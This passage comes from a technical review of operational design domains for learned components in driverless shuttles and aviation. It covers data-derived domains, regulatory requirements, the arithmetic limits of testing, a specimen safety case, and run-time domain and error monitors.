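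In their view, tightening the ODD, testing more edge cases and adding training data would at best "plug a few more holes", and the effort might be out of proportion to the benefit. They propose that developers still design the model from a human-written domain, but then examine the trained model to find its actual domain and the gaps between the two. Safety analysts would look for ways to make each gap harmless at the level of the whole system, and developers would train the model further only where a gap is severe and no other remedy works better. Run-time monitors would detect the edges of the actual domain, and their designers would not assume that fog or rain must be hard for a model because they are hard for people.

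Ryan and McDermid argue for this position but don't test it with an experiment. One mural shows that gaps exist, but not how common they are. Ryan and McDermid are also unsure whether the proposal is feasible. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into a description of the world that safety analysts can use. Retraining could change the actual domain, and then the interrogation and the safety measures based on it would need to be redone.

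Translation is the central problem. If developers solve it, they get another readable domain, although a better informed one; otherwise, analysts have a boundary they can't reason about.

Engineers and regulators need a readable description of the domain. A developer has to decide which images to collect before there is a model to examine, and an authority has to be able to ask about the system's limits in words. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), suggests asking applicants where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and what the system should not be used for, which nobody could answer in terms of 6.2 million pixel values.

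Ryan and McDermid don't reject readable descriptions of the domain, since their own procedure starts from one written by humans. Their objection applies when a developer treats the description as evidence that the system works. "Dry roads in daylight" is a usable instruction to an operator, but it gives no reason to believe that the detector works in those conditions.

### Drawing the boundary around recorded data

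Some researchers have tried to derive the domain from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build it from records of operation, where each record is a list of numbers such as speed and altitude. Every record that counts as inside the domain becomes an anchor point *x*ᵢ. The method gives each anchor a *kernel*, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

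αᵢ(*x*) = exp( −½ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*x* − *x*ᵢ) )

The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly the bell falls along each attribute. A second formula combines the kernels into one score, which the paper calls the affinity:

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the anchors. A condition *x* is inside the domain if α(*x*) is at least a threshold ζ. Two anchors that each contribute 0.6 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so several fairly similar records can together count as much as one very similar record.

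The width of each kernel comes from the data. An anchor with close neighbours gets a wide kernel, up to √(ln *N*) times the typical gap between neighbours, where *N* is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors that is about 2.6 gaps. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels, so a stray record doesn't add a large region to the domain. To set ζ, the developer holds back some records and chooses what share of such records the domain may wrongly exclude, for example 10%. If the developer also has records of conditions that must stay outside, the method shrinks the most influential kernels until the score at each of those points is low enough.

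A simpler alternative is the *convex hull*, the tightest shape without dents or holes that contains every record. However, it also covers any gap in the middle of the records. If the shuttle's detector failed in a patch at the centre of the rain-and-sun rectangle, the hull of the successful trips would include that patch. Christensen and colleagues tested this by removing one region from data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the kernel method. Once the developer supplied records from the region as exclusions, the kernel method's figure fell to 0.55%.

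The main test used the vertical and horizontal parts of the same system, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. The researchers already knew the intended domain of each part, so they could check the method against a million sample conditions. With ζ set for a 10% limit on wrongful exclusion, more than 99% of the conditions that the method placed inside a domain belonged there. But it included only 59% of the conditions that belonged in the vertical system's domain and 46% for the horizontal one, so an operator who adopted the result would lose roughly half of the permitted conditions. The 10% limit holds only for new conditions that resemble the records, and the records did not cover large parts of either domain.

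Those tests compare the derived domain with an intended domain, which is another *S*. They don't show that the collision-avoidance models work inside it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds where operational data are dense, so unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the domain. If the shuttle had often driven through wet evenings, the derived domain would include the dangerous corner unless someone had labelled those trips as failures. The researchers have not tested how the method handles wrong labels or a change in conditions between development and operation.

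The method also works poorly with many attributes and few records. In a synthetic five-attribute test with ζ fixed at 0.5, the derived and true domains had an overlap score of at most 0.03 under the standard rule for kernel width, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A different width raised the score to as much as 0.59. Most written ODDs have more than five attributes. Christensen and colleagues present the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, meant to support expert-written domains rather than replace them.

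### Learning where a detector fails

Salvi and colleagues start from a detector's mistakes, which brings them closer to *V*. They ran a publicly available version of YOLOv5 on driving images from the BDD100k dataset, using 6,127 images for learning and 2,626 for checking. Each image came with labels for weather, type of scene and time of day. The researchers added measurements such as brightness, contrast and clearness, and recorded whether the detector had missed an object.

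Their algorithm sorts images with similar conditions into groups, which the paper calls dataclouds. Each group has a prototype *p*, a typical set of conditions. An image with conditions *o* belongs to the group to the degree

μ(*o*) = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖² / σ²),

where σ measures how spread out the group is. Membership is a matter of degree, which is why engineers call such systems fuzzy. Each group also has a rule that people can read: if the conditions resemble this prototype, the detector is reliable, or it is not.

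The algorithm found ten groups, and the rules marked two of them as unreliable. Salvi and colleagues then wrote an ODD in the style of ISO 34503. It includes clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, on city streets and highways, by day, at dawn or dusk and at night. Two conditional exclusions remove the unreliable groups:

- clear nights on city streets, at a brightness of 18.2, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12
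- overcast days on city streets, at a brightness of 111.2, a contrast of 3.28 and a clearness of 0.48

The domain therefore includes a snowy street by day but excludes one kind of overcast day. Few people drafting the domain from experience would have guessed that, which supports Ryan and McDermid's warning about human ideas of difficulty.

The exclusions, however, omit the formula's gradual boundary. They copy the prototype's values, so each gives a single point where an ODD needs a range. Read literally, the first would bar an image with a brightness of 18.2 and allow one of 18.3. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one prototype may represent its group poorly and that the rules depend on the quality of the human labels.

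The new ODD is also reliable only in a relative sense. It covered 87% of the images kept for checking, and the published results imply that the detector still missed something in roughly 40% of those. Many such misses are harmless, so the researchers also estimated the risk of missing a stopped car directly ahead. They put the miss rate in the eight remaining groups at 0.232 and assumed one stopped car every 500 m, a speed of 40 km/h and ten images a second. Under these assumptions, the chance that an image contains a stopped car is about 0.0022. Multiplying this by the miss rate gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per image, or about one every three minutes.

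That figure is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every miss as a crash, whereas in the researchers' scenario a crash takes fourteen misses in a row. They set no acceptable limit and leave that judgement to a safety expert. When they tried the learned rules as a run-time monitor inside the new ODD, about 0.5% of the images contained a dangerous miss, and the monitor caught none of those misses. The method removed two bad regions from the stated domain, but under any strict requirement much of what remains lies outside *V*.

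### Aviation's two domains

EASA, the European aviation regulator, addresses part of the mismatch by asking for two domains, one for the system and one for its learned component, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). Aircraft makers already record the conditions for which they design a product, but EASA considers this practice too informal for systems that contain AI and the records not detailed enough for managing training data.

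EASA's terms can mislead readers who are used to those for road vehicles. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain", which for road vehicles means any conditions the vehicle may meet in the real world. It uses "operational design domain" only for the conditions of the learned component, which it calls the "AI/ML constituent". "System domain" and "component domain" are clearer terms for these two sets of conditions.

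In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe flights in which a drone at the German Aerospace Center imitated an air taxi approaching a landing pad, while a learned detector was used to detect people on the ground. The component domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds of 0 to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll angles of no more than 10°, the conditions under which the team had recorded the training images. Outside that altitude range, people would appear too small or too large for the detector.

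The drone can fly at 10 m, and it must pass through that height every time it lands. The detector is outside its domain for the last 20 m of the descent, so the drone needs another way to confirm that the pad is clear. If the developer stated a single domain for the whole aircraft, they would have to either bar the drone from landing or claim that the detector works at every height.

The component domain also uses quantities that directly affect the input, such as altitude, which determines how many pixels a person fills. This brings *S* closer to *V* but doesn't make them equal, because the limits describe the conditions under which the team collected images, not those under which the detector succeeded. Torens and colleagues mention time of day and image brightness as further limits but leave them out of their example.

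Developers still largely decide for themselves how to get from the system domain to the component domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on this step. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) propose working from the data instead of the scenarios that car makers use.

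EASA's guidance also asks developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the component domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as proving that the domain has no critical gaps, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, part of a doctoral project, Rabe proposes looking for such gaps by dividing the ODD into scenarios and linking each one to the data points that show it. The developer can then see which scenarios have too few data points and collect more. For the shuttle, this would reveal that the training set contained hardly any wet evenings, if the attributes included both rain and sun elevation. It would not reveal that a detector trained on thousands of wet evenings still failed, and it could not find the mural if nobody had listed murals.

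None of this was binding in September 2026. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and six months later the agency had not yet published its responses, according to the journalist Matt Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. An industry standard built around the "ML constituent" was still a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) described its first issue as limited to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

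In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The component domain is harder to define for such a system, because the conditions in its training data depend partly on what it did.

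## Testing the domain and arguing that it is safe

An ODD may include conditions in which the model fails, and developers look for those conditions mainly by testing. The ODD lists conditions, such as "dry road, daylight, pedestrians present", but a test must also specify events, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 18 km/h. Engineers call such a sequence a *scenario*, and any one ODD contains an unlimited number of them.

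### From conditions to scenarios

An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU law on approving driverless vehicles, gives a way to derive scenarios from an ODD. For the shuttle it would work like this:

1. The developer lists the objects that the ODD admits, such as pedestrians, cyclists and debris.
2. For each object, the developer lists what it might do. A pedestrian might use a crossing, cross elsewhere or walk along the pavement.
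3. The developer matches each event with an acceptable response, such as yielding or stopping.
4. The developer replaces words with numbers. "A pedestrian crosses" becomes a range of walking speeds and distances, and each test takes one value from each range.

This produces scenarios for ordinary traffic. The developer then adds critical scenarios, such as a low sun that dazzles the cameras, and failure scenarios, in which part of the vehicle breaks.

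ISO 34502 (2022), the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, sorts critical scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from perception, the surrounding traffic, or control of the vehicle. For the shuttle, these could be glare, a cyclist who swerves, and a gust of wind. The standard covers limited-access roads such as motorways, so the shuttle's developer can use the method but has to supply the urban scenarios.

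The numbers in step 4 determine how hard the tests are, so they need to be justified. UN rules for lane-keeping systems forbid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" without giving a figure for either. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2022), de Gelder and Op den Camp propose taking the range of test values from driving data recorded under the conditions in the ODD. They estimate how often each type of scenario occurs, fit a curve to each type's measurements, and choose a range wide enough that an hour of driving has less than a 1% chance of producing a case outside it. For cars cutting in, the range extends down to a gap of 0.81 m.

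At a 1% chance per hour, the study's 63 hours of data should contain fewer than one case outside the range, so the limit depends more on the fitted curve than on the recorded data. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would meet about ten such cases every hour. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that a large fleet may need a much lower threshold, which requires more data.

A scenario also needs a pass mark, which can depend on details that the ODD leaves out. When another vehicle cuts in, EU law requires the automated vehicle to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

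*t* = *v* / 2β + ρ + τ / 2,

where *v* is the closing speed, β the strongest braking that the rule assumes, ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 s), and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For belted passengers β is 6 m/s². For standing passengers it is only 2.4 m/s², since harder braking would throw them over. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, *t* is 0.71 s with belted passengers and 1.32 s with standing ones. Suppose a car pulls out and stops 5 m ahead of the shuttle, which is doing 20 km/h and would hit it in 0.9 s. With belted passengers the shuttle has to avoid the crash, but with standing passengers a crash would not count as a failure. The shuttle's ten-line ODD doesn't mention whether passengers may stand, so a tester could not tell which pass mark applies.

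### Inside, across the boundary and outside

Most tests take place inside the domain, where the vehicle will operate, and they should include conditions close to the domain's limits. Passing a test at noon with 5 km of visibility does not show that a shuttle can cope with 200 m of visibility and the sun one degree above the horizon, both of which its ODD allows.

Tests across the boundary check whether the vehicle detects an exit and what it does next. For the shuttle, testers could wet the road while it drives, then measure how long it takes to react and how far it travels before it stops. They should repeat this at awkward places, such as the middle of a junction. They also need to look for unnecessary stops. The surface sensor can be wrong by 0.05 mm and the shuttle stops at a reading of 0.05 mm, so in the worst case it will stop on a dry road. The EU's tests must confirm, among other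 things, that a vehicle doesn't keep blocking the lane with safety stops.

The main test outside the domain checks that the vehicle does not engage. Testers park the shuttle on a wet road and try to start it. They then disconnect the surface sensor and try again on a dry road, where the shuttle should not start either, because it can no longer detect whether the road is dry. Draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats activation as one of the ways a feature can operate outside its ODD.

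It is also worth switching off the domain monitor on a closed track and letting the shuttle drive in the rain. No monitor catches every exit, and the risk from those it misses is roughly

exits per year × share of exits missed × chance of harm per missed exit.

Tests across the boundary estimate the middle term, but only driving outside the domain gives evidence about the last term. A missed exit matters much less if the shuttle drives tolerably on a wet road than if it slides through a crossing.

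### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose an ODD has twelve attributes, such as rainfall, light and traffic density, and the developer divides each into four levels. That gives 4¹², or 16,777,216, combinations. One crew working around the clock on a test track would need about 319 years to test them all at ten minutes each.

Simulation is faster, and a developer with enough computers could run each combination once, but one run covers only one scenario with one set of values. If each combination needs 40 scenarios, and each scenario has five quantities with ten possible values each, the total is about 67 trillion runs. A thousand computers, each finishing one run per second, would take about 2,100 years. The four levels also simplify conditions such as rainfall and light, which vary continuously.

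Testing every combination of twelve attributes with four levels each would take 16.8 million tests, so developers test a selection. *Pairwise* testing selects combinations so that every level of every attribute appears at least once with every level of every other attribute. Two four-level attributes have 16 pairs of levels, and each test covers only one of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. Sixteen tests are enough for at most five such attributes. For twelve, the software that selects the combinations usually needs a few dozen.

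Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three conditions coincide. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect pedestrians only when the sun is low, the road is pale concrete and the pedestrian wears light clothing. Three attributes with four levels each have 64 combinations, so a set of 30 tests can include at most 30 of them and has at most a 47% chance of including this one.

A component may pass a test even when the test includes a combination of conditions that makes it fail. In the earlier example of light rain and a low sun, the detector missed one pedestrian in ten. Pairwise testing would include that combination, because it involves only two attributes, but the detector would still pass a test with one pedestrian nine times out of ten. Testers would need 29 pedestrians in those conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Testing a combination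 once is therefore weak evidence about any component that fails only some of the time, as learned components usually do.

The order of conditions also matters. A camera that works in bright sun and in a dark underpass may fail for a second when the shuttle drives from one into the other. A list of combinations will not include this transition unless the drafter adds it as an attribute.

### What a million miles can show

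Road testing seems to avoid the problem of selection because the vehicle meets conditions in their natural proportions, but it therefore provides little evidence about rare conditions. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*n*, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound on the rate. After a million miles without a failure, the upper bound on the overall rate is therefore about 3 per million miles.

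Now suppose that glare from a low sun fills 0.1% of the driving. A million miles then include only 1,000 miles of glare, and driving those without a failure bounds the failure rate in glare only to about 3 per 1,000 miles. A vehicle that fails on average once every 500 miles in glare would still have a 14% chance of completing them without a failure. Its failures in glare would add only 2 per million miles to the overall rate, which would be hard to notice.

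Bounding the rate in glare to 3 per million miles would take a billion miles of ordinary driving. Testers can reduce that distance by seeking out glare, for example by driving east at sunrise. If a tenth of their test miles had glare, ten million miles would be enough. They can also simulate glare, provided that it affects the simulated camera as real glare affects the real one. EU law lets manufacturers use simulation if they show that its results match physical tests, but authorities cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone.

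Splitting the record by condition at least keeps good results in some conditions from hiding bad results in others, but a developer can't split it very finely. A million miles spread evenly over 16.8 million combinations of conditions would leave about 100 m of driving for each.

The same arithmetic limits what developers can show about deaths. The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative target for market entry. Demonstrating that from road experience alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Ten shuttles running twelve hours a day would need nearly 700 years, and strictly the count would start again whenever the developer changed the model. Developers therefore have to combine road experience with other evidence, and they need a way to show how all of it together supports the claim that the system is safe.

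### What UL 4600 asks for

The American standard UL 4600 requires that combination in the form of a safety case. Its third edition, from March 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The web store of ANSI, the American standards institute, lists this edition as the most recent.

On the ODD, UL 4600 expects the safety case to deal with five matters:

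- **Definition.** The developer has to state what the ODD is.
- **Completeness.** The developer has to argue that the definition covers every aspect of the environment that matters for safety.
- **Detection of exits.** The vehicle, or someone responsible for it, has to notice when conditions leave the ODD.
- **Behaviour outside.** The risk has to stay acceptable after an exit, even one too sudden for an orderly stop.
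- **Change.** Someone has to notice when the world alters, for instance when a new kind of scooter appears on the streets, and revise the ODD and the argument.

The standard supports this with lists of "prompt elements", topics that a design team has to consider. Its scope statement, reproduced by the engineering reference site GlobalSpec, describes these lists as non-exhaustive. One of its examples is the first vehicle sent into an open field for overflow parking, where there are no lane markings and cows and hay bales are scattered around. If the ODD includes that situation, the safety case has to address it, even if the developer simply wrote "event parking" without thinking of cows in a field.

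UL 4600 does not set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum failure rate. Underwriters Laboratories describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. The lack of fixed thresholds suits a field in which products and domains differ so much, but two assessors could disagree about whether the same argument is good enough.

### What regulators require of a declared domain

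In the EU, the manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD and declares them when it applies for approval. The vehicle must recognise the conditions in its ODD, including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings and type of road. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate leaving the ODD. The shuttle must therefore respond to an approaching shower as well as to a wet road.

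The approval authority selects the combinations of test parameters and also checks what the vehicle does at the ODD's limits. The manufacturer must convince the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control in untested conditions inside the ODD. The authority leaves out any scenario on the law's standard list that lies outside the ODD. A narrow ODD therefore means fewer driving tests, but the vehicle has to detect more exits from it.

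EU law is stricter than J3016 about brief lapses. When the vehicle reaches a boundary of the ODD, it must manoeuvre to a safe stop, and the general rules make no exception for a few metres of missing paint. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds an exception for automated valet parking. If a car only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, it may carry on once it has confirmed that it is still inside. The amendment also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the domain, such as the closure of a car park ramp.

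At the UN, the vehicle regulations forum voted for two sets of rules on 24 June 2026, a date given in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They have different legal effects, and neither binds manufacturers automatically:

- UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026 and can't be before the end of January 2027.
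- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries outside that arrangement, including the United States. It now exists as a formal text, but each country has to bring it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that a country may decline if it gives written reasons.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD but does not prescribe a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the UN working group explained in March 2026 that both texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is reasonable, because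 the arithmetic above shows that no fixed set of tests could cover a domain. But it makes the result depend heavily on how well the authority can judge an argument.

The UN plans to adopt guidance in March 2027 on interpreting the rules. Under a draft passage summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a company may be able to expand into a new district without changing the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. The draft treats places with different traffic laws or driving behaviour separately.

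In September 2026 the UK told the working group that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment, and listed open questions about what a vehicle should record after it leaves its ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a second phase of work includes the safety case and the missing scheme for describing an ODD, with proposals due by January 2029.

National rules also vary. China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems in July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. California already restricts vehicles to particular conditions through its permits. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) analyses mismatches between such regulations and proposes an approach in which the ODD is central. This would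 help a manufacturer only if regulators understood the same ODD in the same way.

### A specimen argument for the shuttle

*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, requires the developer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The table below applies this structure to the shuttle, using invented evidence. The overall claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the loop between the station and the hospital, within its dry-road, daylight ODD.

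| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A. The ODD fits the loop | Route survey; ten years of weather records | Streets change after the survey |
| B. The shuttle drives safely in the conditions tested | 40 pairwise combinations with 60 scenarios each; 20,000 km with a safety driver | The simulator may make the sensors look better than they are |
| **C. No untested condition inside the ODD makes it unsafe (weakest evidence)** | Expert review; no serious failures so far | The experts may have overlooked an attribute |
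| D. It detects a wet road | 300 wettings, none missed | Testers used only two kinds of asphalt |
| E. It stops safely after an exit | 120 stops around the loop | Few took place in heavy traffic |
| F. It refuses to start outside the ODD | 50 attempts at each limit | Testers tried few combinations of faults |
| G. The operator keeps the ODD and the argument current | Monthly surveys; new tests after each model update | Busy staff may skip steps |

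The 300 successes supporting claim D show only that the share of missed exits is at most about 1%. If the road becomes wet during service 100 times a year, the operator has to allow for one missed exit a year. The argument therefore also needs results from driving the shuttle on a wet track with the monitor off, which the table does not include.

Claim C is even weaker, because its evidence is that nobody has seen a failure in tests the developer chose from a list of attributes that may be incomplete. Claims D, E and F can't compensate, because a shuttle that fails inside its ODD hasn't left it, so there is no exit to detect.

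The road driving adds little evidence about safety in conditions such as low sun. If glare is present for 0.1% of the 20,000 km, the shuttle has driven only 20 km in it. Driving that distance without a failure can't rule out a rate of 3 failures per 20 km, which is more than one for every two trips around the 4 km loop.

Hawkins advises developers to restrict the operating conditions further when they cannot show that the system is safe enough. The shuttle's developer could require the sun to be at least 10° above the horizon, which would rule out some early and late services. Alternatively, testers could stage 300 pedestrian crossings in glare. If the detector missed none, they could conclude that it misses at most about 1% of pedestrians in those conditions, but that rate may still be too high for a street outside a hospital.

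Both remedies work only for conditions someone has already thought of. For the rest of claim C, the developer depends on reports from the road after launch. The safety case should therefore name the person who reads those reports and give that person the authority to suspend the service when a report contradicts the claim.

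## Checking at run time whether the system is still inside

One claim in the shuttle's safety case is that the shuttle detects a wet road. In service, the domain monitor does this. ISO expects the system to be able to determine whether it is still inside its ODD, but ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring. A developer therefore knows that the shuttle has to measure rainfall, but has to decide alone how accurate the gauge must be and how often the software must read it.

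### The domain monitor as an algorithm

The simplest version comes from Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Each line of the ODD becomes a statement that compares one attribute with one value, such as "road type = motorway". If *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the statements, then the current conditions *c(t)* are inside the stated domain *S* exactly when every statement is true:

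*c(t)* ∈ *S* ⇔ *L*₁(*c(t)*) ∧ *L*₂(*c(t)*) ∧ … ∧ *L*ₙ(*c(t)*)

It is easy to make small mistakes when writing an ODD as a formula. Shakeri's example in words allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formal statement requires less than 60 km/h, so a vehicle doing exactly 60 is inside one version and outside the other. The formula also allows anything it doesn't exclude by default, so the shuttle's developer has to add statements that exclude everything the ODD doesn't list.

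Shakeri leaves measurement error and time limits to later work, but a monitor on a real vehicle has to handle both. For the shuttle, the algorithm could run like this:

1. The software reads the latest value of each attribute and the time of the measurement. A missing or outdated value counts as "unknown".
2. It compares each value with its limit, after moving the limit inwards by the largest likely measurement error. The result is "inside", "outside" or "unknown".
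3. It combines the results. A single "outside" puts the shuttle outside its ODD. If there is no "outside" but at least one "unknown", the software can't confirm that the shuttle is inside.
4. It waits for several readings that agree, so that one bad reading does not stop the shuttle.
5. It repeats the comparison for the places and times that the shuttle is about to reach.

How to treat "unknown" is a safety decision. Torens and colleagues take the strict view that the learned component can't be used safely when an attribute has no working sensor, because nobody can establish whether the system is inside its ODD. The shuttle's test with a disconnected surface sensor is already based on this view.

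The shuttle keeps moving while the software waits for sensor readings to agree. Suppose the surface sensor reports every two seconds and the software waits for three wet readings in a row. If the road becomes wet just after a reading, the third wet reading arrives six seconds later. At 20 km/h, the shuttle drives 33 m on a wet road before it starts to brake.

A forecast can recover some of that time. For a quantity that changes steadily, the time left before an exit is roughly

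(limit − current value) / rate of change.

Torens and colleagues use a cruder method for their drone. They set warning limits 5 m inside the altitude limits of 20 and 50 m, so the software warns at 25 and 45 m. This gives five seconds' warning when the drone climbs at 1 m/s, but only one second at 5 m/s. If the software divided the distance to the limit by the drone's vertical speed, the developer could set a fixed warning time instead of a fixed distance.

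A weather radar can forecast rain, which the shuttle's own sensors cannot. If a shower is 5 km away and approaching at 30 km/h, it will arrive in ten minutes. A lap of the 4 km loop takes twelve minutes at 20 km/h, so the shuttle should not start one. Shakeri's formal model allows this kind of check because its attributes have values at every time and place. The software can evaluate the same statements for the hospital entrance ten minutes from now as for the shuttle's current position.

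### From words to sensor readings

Someone has to match each attribute in the ODD to a quantity the vehicle measures. Torens and colleagues wrote software that turns an ODD into monitoring rules automatically, but they still had to do this matching by hand for the drone's log files. The ODD gave altitude in metres above the landing site, and the log gave it in millimetres above sea level, so the limits of 20 and 50 m had to be converted to 200 and 230 m above sea level. If an engineer forgot to convert the millimetres, the monitor would report an exit at every reading, and someone would soon notice the error.

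Other mismatches are harder to notice. For pitch and roll, the team pointed to a log of attitude setpoints, which are the angles that the drone's autopilot software is aiming for. A gust could tilt the drone beyond its 10° limit while the setpoint stayed at 3°, and a monitor that read the setpoint would miss the violation. The team's monitor flagged an altitude violation in a recorded flight and violations that the researchers created in a flight simulator, but the paper gives no error rates.

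No sensor on an ordinary car directly measures some attributes, such as whether the car is at an intersection or on a sharp curve. Even a road sensor may not distinguish cobblestones from concrete. The vehicle has to infer such attributes from a map or a camera image.

In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum studied how well people and language models can judge such conditions from images. They split the ODD of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, into 11 conditions and labelled 1,500 images from recorded drives by hand. They disagreed with each other at first and had to write extra rules, for example on when a curve counts as sharp. One image of a hiking trail satisfied every written condition, although comma.ai surely never meant the software to drive there.

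Next, the researchers put each condition as a yes-or-no question to language models that accept images. Of the 761 images that people had placed outside the ODD, OpenAI's GPT-4V wrongly accepted 104 (14%), and the open model Vicuna accepted 650 (85%). GPT-4V was also too strict, accepting only 294 of the 739 images that were inside, partly because it often answered that it was unsure. Both models date from 2023, and current ones would probably read the images better, but they still couldn't determine what "sharp" means if the ODD doesn't define it.

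The study's best-known result is that 46.4% and 42.4% of the sampled images from two of comma.ai's own datasets lay outside the company's ODD. The sampling inflates these figures. Half of the sampled images were ones the researchers counted as failures because different versions of openpilot disagreed about the steering angle by more than 45°, but failures made up only 2% of all the recordings. Another 13% met the criterion for a pass. If those proportions held in each dataset, the share outside the ODD among passes and failures together would still be about 30% in one dataset and 20% in the other.

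Failures inside the ODD matter more for run-time monitoring because no domain monitor can detect them. In the same two datasets, 30.8% and 26.4% of the images on which the system failed met every ODD condition.

### Three ways to look for trouble

A monitor usually can't compare a model's answers with the correct ones, because the correct answers aren't available in service, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes. Engineers therefore watch for signs that an answer may be wrong, such as a change in the inputs. The available checks differ in which signs they use.

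An *attribute monitor* is a domain monitor of the kind described above. Its score can be the smallest safety margin across all attributes:

*a* = minᵢ (*d*ᵢ / *ε*ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance from the reading to the nearest limit, negative if the reading is beyond it, and *ε*ᵢ is the largest measurement error. The monitor raises an alarm if *a* ≤ 1. For the shuttle's water film, a reading of 0.05 mm gives (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 1 and stops the shuttle.

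A simple *out-of-distribution detector* measures a few properties of each image, such as brightness. Let *z*ⱼ be the value of property *j*, and *F*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ) the share of training images with a lower value. The score is

*u* = minⱼ min( *F*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ), 1 − *F*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ) ),

and the detector raises an alarm if *u* falls below a threshold such as 0.01. An image brighter than 99.5% of the training images scores 0.005 and sets off the alarm.

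An *error-predicting monitor* learns from past failures or successes. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained one to predict collisions from the messages that pass between the parts of a driving system, including detected objects, predicted movements, the planned path and the control commands. If **m**ₜ stands for all the messages at time *t*, the risk score is

*r*ₜ = σ( *f*(**m**ₜ₋₄, …, **m**ₜ) ),

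where *f* is a neural network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The five sets of messages cover a quarter of a second. During training, the correct answer was 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when *r*ₜ reaches a chosen threshold.

| Check | What it can miss | When it raises a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute monitor | Conditions that the ODD has no term for, and failures inside the ODD | The system is outside its ODD but copes |
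| Out-of-distribution detector | Failures on inputs that look ordinary | The input is unusual but the model handles it |
| Error-predicting monitor | Kinds of failure absent from its training data | The situation resembles past failures but ends well |

When the pedestrian detector misses everyone with an umbrella, the attribute monitor reports nothing because the ODD has no term for umbrellas. A simple out-of-distribution detector also reports nothing, because one umbrella barely changes the brightness of an image. An error-predicting monitor might catch the failure, but only if its training data contained enough such misses.

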